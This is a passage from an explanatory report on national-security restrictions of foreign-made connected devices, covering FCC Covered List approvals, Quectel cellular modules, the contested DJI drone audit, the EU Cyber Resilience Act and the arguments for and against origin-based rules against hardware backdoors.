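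By late November 2026, 71 companies had approvals, according to Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026). The average review took 24 days, down from 40, and the companies had promised $4.4 billion in investment. The agencies may examine some products themselves, but 24 days would be very little time to analyze firmware thoroughly, let alone chips. Most approvals have gone to companies from the United States or allied countries, so the agencies are probably assessing the company more than the device.

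The government has also narrowed some entries. In January 2026 it granted exemptions through the end of the year to drones the Pentagon had already cleared and to parts with enough American content. Intel received a one-year waiver to modify the foreign-made robots in its chip factories. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* says Intel could not replace those robots with American ones.

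### Cellular modules

The maker of the cellular module inside a sensor can usually update the module's firmware over the mobile network, where the owner's firewall cannot block the update. According to WireScreen's *The Module Wars* (2026), the Chinese company Quectel has 40–45% of the world market and shipped more than 100 million modules in 2024. WireScreen sells supply-chain data, so it benefits from concern about hidden suppliers.

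Members of Congress asked the FCC in 2023 to consider listing Quectel and its Chinese competitor Fibocom, and the FCC passed the request to the security agencies. In May 2026, CE Pro's *US Admin Reportedly Mulling Ban on Chinese-Made Cellular Modules* relayed a Financial Times report that the administration was considering a ban. No determination had followed by July, and Steptoe's November account of the list does not include modules, so the proposal appears undecided.

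Under a 2025 rule, a listing would block authorisation of any new device that contains a radio module from the listed company. For now, the restriction is narrower. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from buying modules directly from companies that it designates as Chinese military companies, which include Quectel. A ban covering contractors' devices is due a year later. Quectel denies military ties and has sued over the designation.

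*The Risks of Chinese-Produced Cellular Modules* (Montgomery and Burnham, 2026) says that an American's connected doorbell, refrigerator or thermostat "may already be sending data to the Chinese government" through one of these modules. This overstates the risk in homes, where most of these products use Wi-Fi. The concern is more reasonable for pipeline monitors and other remote sensors that depend on the mobile network.

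### The DJI audit

A US law of December 2024 gave the government a year to review the security of DJI's products. If no national security agency cleared them by 23 December 2025, the FCC had to add them to its Covered List. The law did not say which agency should do the review. DroneXL (2025) reported a month before the deadline that no agency had started, and DJI (2025) wrote to the heads of several agencies to ask for an audit, as it had in March and June.

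The audit never took place. The FCC listed DJI and Autel a day before the deadline would have triggered their listing, acting on a determination that covered all foreign drones. The published determination describes general dangers, such as surveillance and remote shutdown. DJI complains that the determination identified no specific vulnerability in its products.

DJI then commissioned its own review from the American security firm OnDefend, which spent five months on two models, the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E. Digital Camera World's *The US never conducted its promised security review of DJI* (2026) and DroneDJ (2026) report that OnDefend found no evidence of data transfers abroad, hidden access or remote manipulation. PetaPixel's *Independent Audit Finds No Security Basis for Restricting DJI in the USA* (2026) reports that, among other checks, the firm imaged the hardware to look for undocumented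 changes and unauthorised transmission paths. DJI also said it was already working on mitigation measures, so the review presumably found some weaknesses.

This examination is more thorough than almost any sensor receives, and it is useful evidence about those two models. But DJI paid for it, and it cannot cover later firmware. A government audit could not have done so either. It could have confirmed the officials' fears by finding a backdoor, but a clean result would not have addressed their main argument, that China could order DJI to send out a harmful update later.

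DJI and Autel have asked the FCC to reconsider its ban. The Pentagon opposed their requests in November 2026 (Cole, 2026, *Pentagon Opposes DJI, Autel Bid To Revisit FCC Ban*). In August, an appeals court partly overturned the Pentagon's earlier win in a separate case about DJI's designation as a Chinese military company, because the government had given no public rationale for the decision (Law360, *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*).

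### Security requirements for every device

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most products that contain software and can connect to another device or a network, regardless of origin. It became law in December 2024, but its duties start in stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duties also cover products already on the market.

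The main requirements start on 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect them against unauthorised access, keep a list of their software components and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The Wansview camera, with its web server flaw from 2002, would have failed the first requirement. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

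For most products, the maker assesses its own compliance. Security cameras, baby monitors and routers are in a stricter class, and their makers can do this only if they follow approved European standards. Otherwise they need an outside assessor. Patient monitors and buses fall under separate laws, so the Act would not have applied to the Contec or Yutong cases.

The Act does not require anyone to search for hidden functions. A program like the one in Zbtlink's routers would breach the rule on unauthorised access, but the rule could be enforced only after somebody found the program. The reporting duty does not help against dishonest makers, who are unlikely to report their own backdoors. The Act works much better against careless makers, who are the more common problem.

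Other rules have similar limits. Since August 2025, the EU has required internet-connected radio equipment to protect networks and personal data. Britain has banned universal default passwords since April 2024 and makes sellers state how long a product will receive security updates. The American Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label.

India comes closest to testing for hidden functions. Since April 2025 it has required makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit hardware, software and source code to approved laboratories. These tests could expose a backdoor in the code, provided that the cameras on sale run the same code. Britain's Huawei centre spent years trying to establish such a match for telecoms equipment.

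Europe gives some weight to a device's origin. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities investigating a risky product must also consider non-technical factors, which can include a foreign government's influence over a supplier. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed powers to restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors.

### The case for origin rules

The argument for origin rules is that a state can compel a manufacturer and that inspection cannot rule out a backdoor. In the drone determination, US officials wrote that some countries' laws can force companies to hand over live images and location data, or to change a drone's behaviour through an update. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work. Inspection before sale cannot detect an order that a government gives later.

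This argument is strong for connected devices whose makers are subject to a rival government, but much weaker for a sensor with no network connection and no updates, because the maker would have to build in the sabotage before sale.

The American category entries also go well beyond the argument, covering products from every foreign country although the officials' legal concern was about "certain" countries. The drone determination gives another reason, that the United States needs its own drone industry. Supply security is a legitimate aim, since a country that imports all its drones could lose access to them in a war. But it differs from keeping backdoors out, and a rule designed for one aim may serve the other poorly.

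### The case against them

The FCC (2026) based the router listing on intrusions, not planted backdoors. It cites the Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon campaigns, which the US government attributes to hackers backed by China. In January 2024 the US Justice Department said that most of the routers in a botnet used by Volt Typhoon were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates. Salt Typhoon exploited known flaws in products from Cisco and other American companies. The listing covers many American-branded routers because they are made abroad, but moving production to the United States would not fix flaws in their code. Requiring manufacturers to provide updates for longer would address the problem more directly.

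A product can also count as American and still contain foreign parts. According to Morrison Foerster, the test in the July listings normally requires American components to make up more than 65% of the cost, and off-the-shelf commercial products can qualify without meeting that threshold. The foreign parts could include a Trojan, which would account for very little of the cost.

WireScreen gives the example of Eagle Electronics, an Ohio company that makes modules under licence from Quectel. The modules are "Made in the USA", but the design is Chinese. Finite State, the firm that examined the Wansview camera, is to compile and audit their firmware in the United States. If that works as planned, it would limit Quectel's control over the software more effectively than a change of factory would, but it would not show whether the chips are free of backdoors.

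A device's origin is also a poor guide for buyers in other countries. Crypto AG's customers bought from neutral Switzerland and got machines that the CIA had weakened. The NSA has tampered with Cisco routers in transit, so a government that applied the American reasoning consistently might exclude American equipment.

The costs fall on buyers as well as on Chinese companies. Chinese modules cost 30–50% less than Western ones, according to WireScreen, and the Swiss supplier u-blox left the market in 2025, citing price pressure from Chinese rivals. The FCC is also restricting where devices may be tested, with a transition period until December 2028. The Legal 500's *FCC Further Restricts Foreign Participation In Equipment Authorization Program* (2026) reports that 82.3% of the testing now takes place in China. American business groups have objected to the device restrictions, according to Law360's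 *FCC Nat'l Security Clampdown Draws Rare Industry Rebukes*.

China's government says that the United States stretches the concept of national security to suppress Chinese companies, and state media make the same argument. *FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms* (Ma, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who call the rule on components protectionist and political. Premier Li Keqiang said in 2019 that China had never asked its companies to spy on other countries and never would, but foreign buyers have no way to verify this.

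China also restricts foreign products on security grounds. In May 2023 its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying memory chips from the American company Micron, citing serious security problems. It did not publish the technical evidence.
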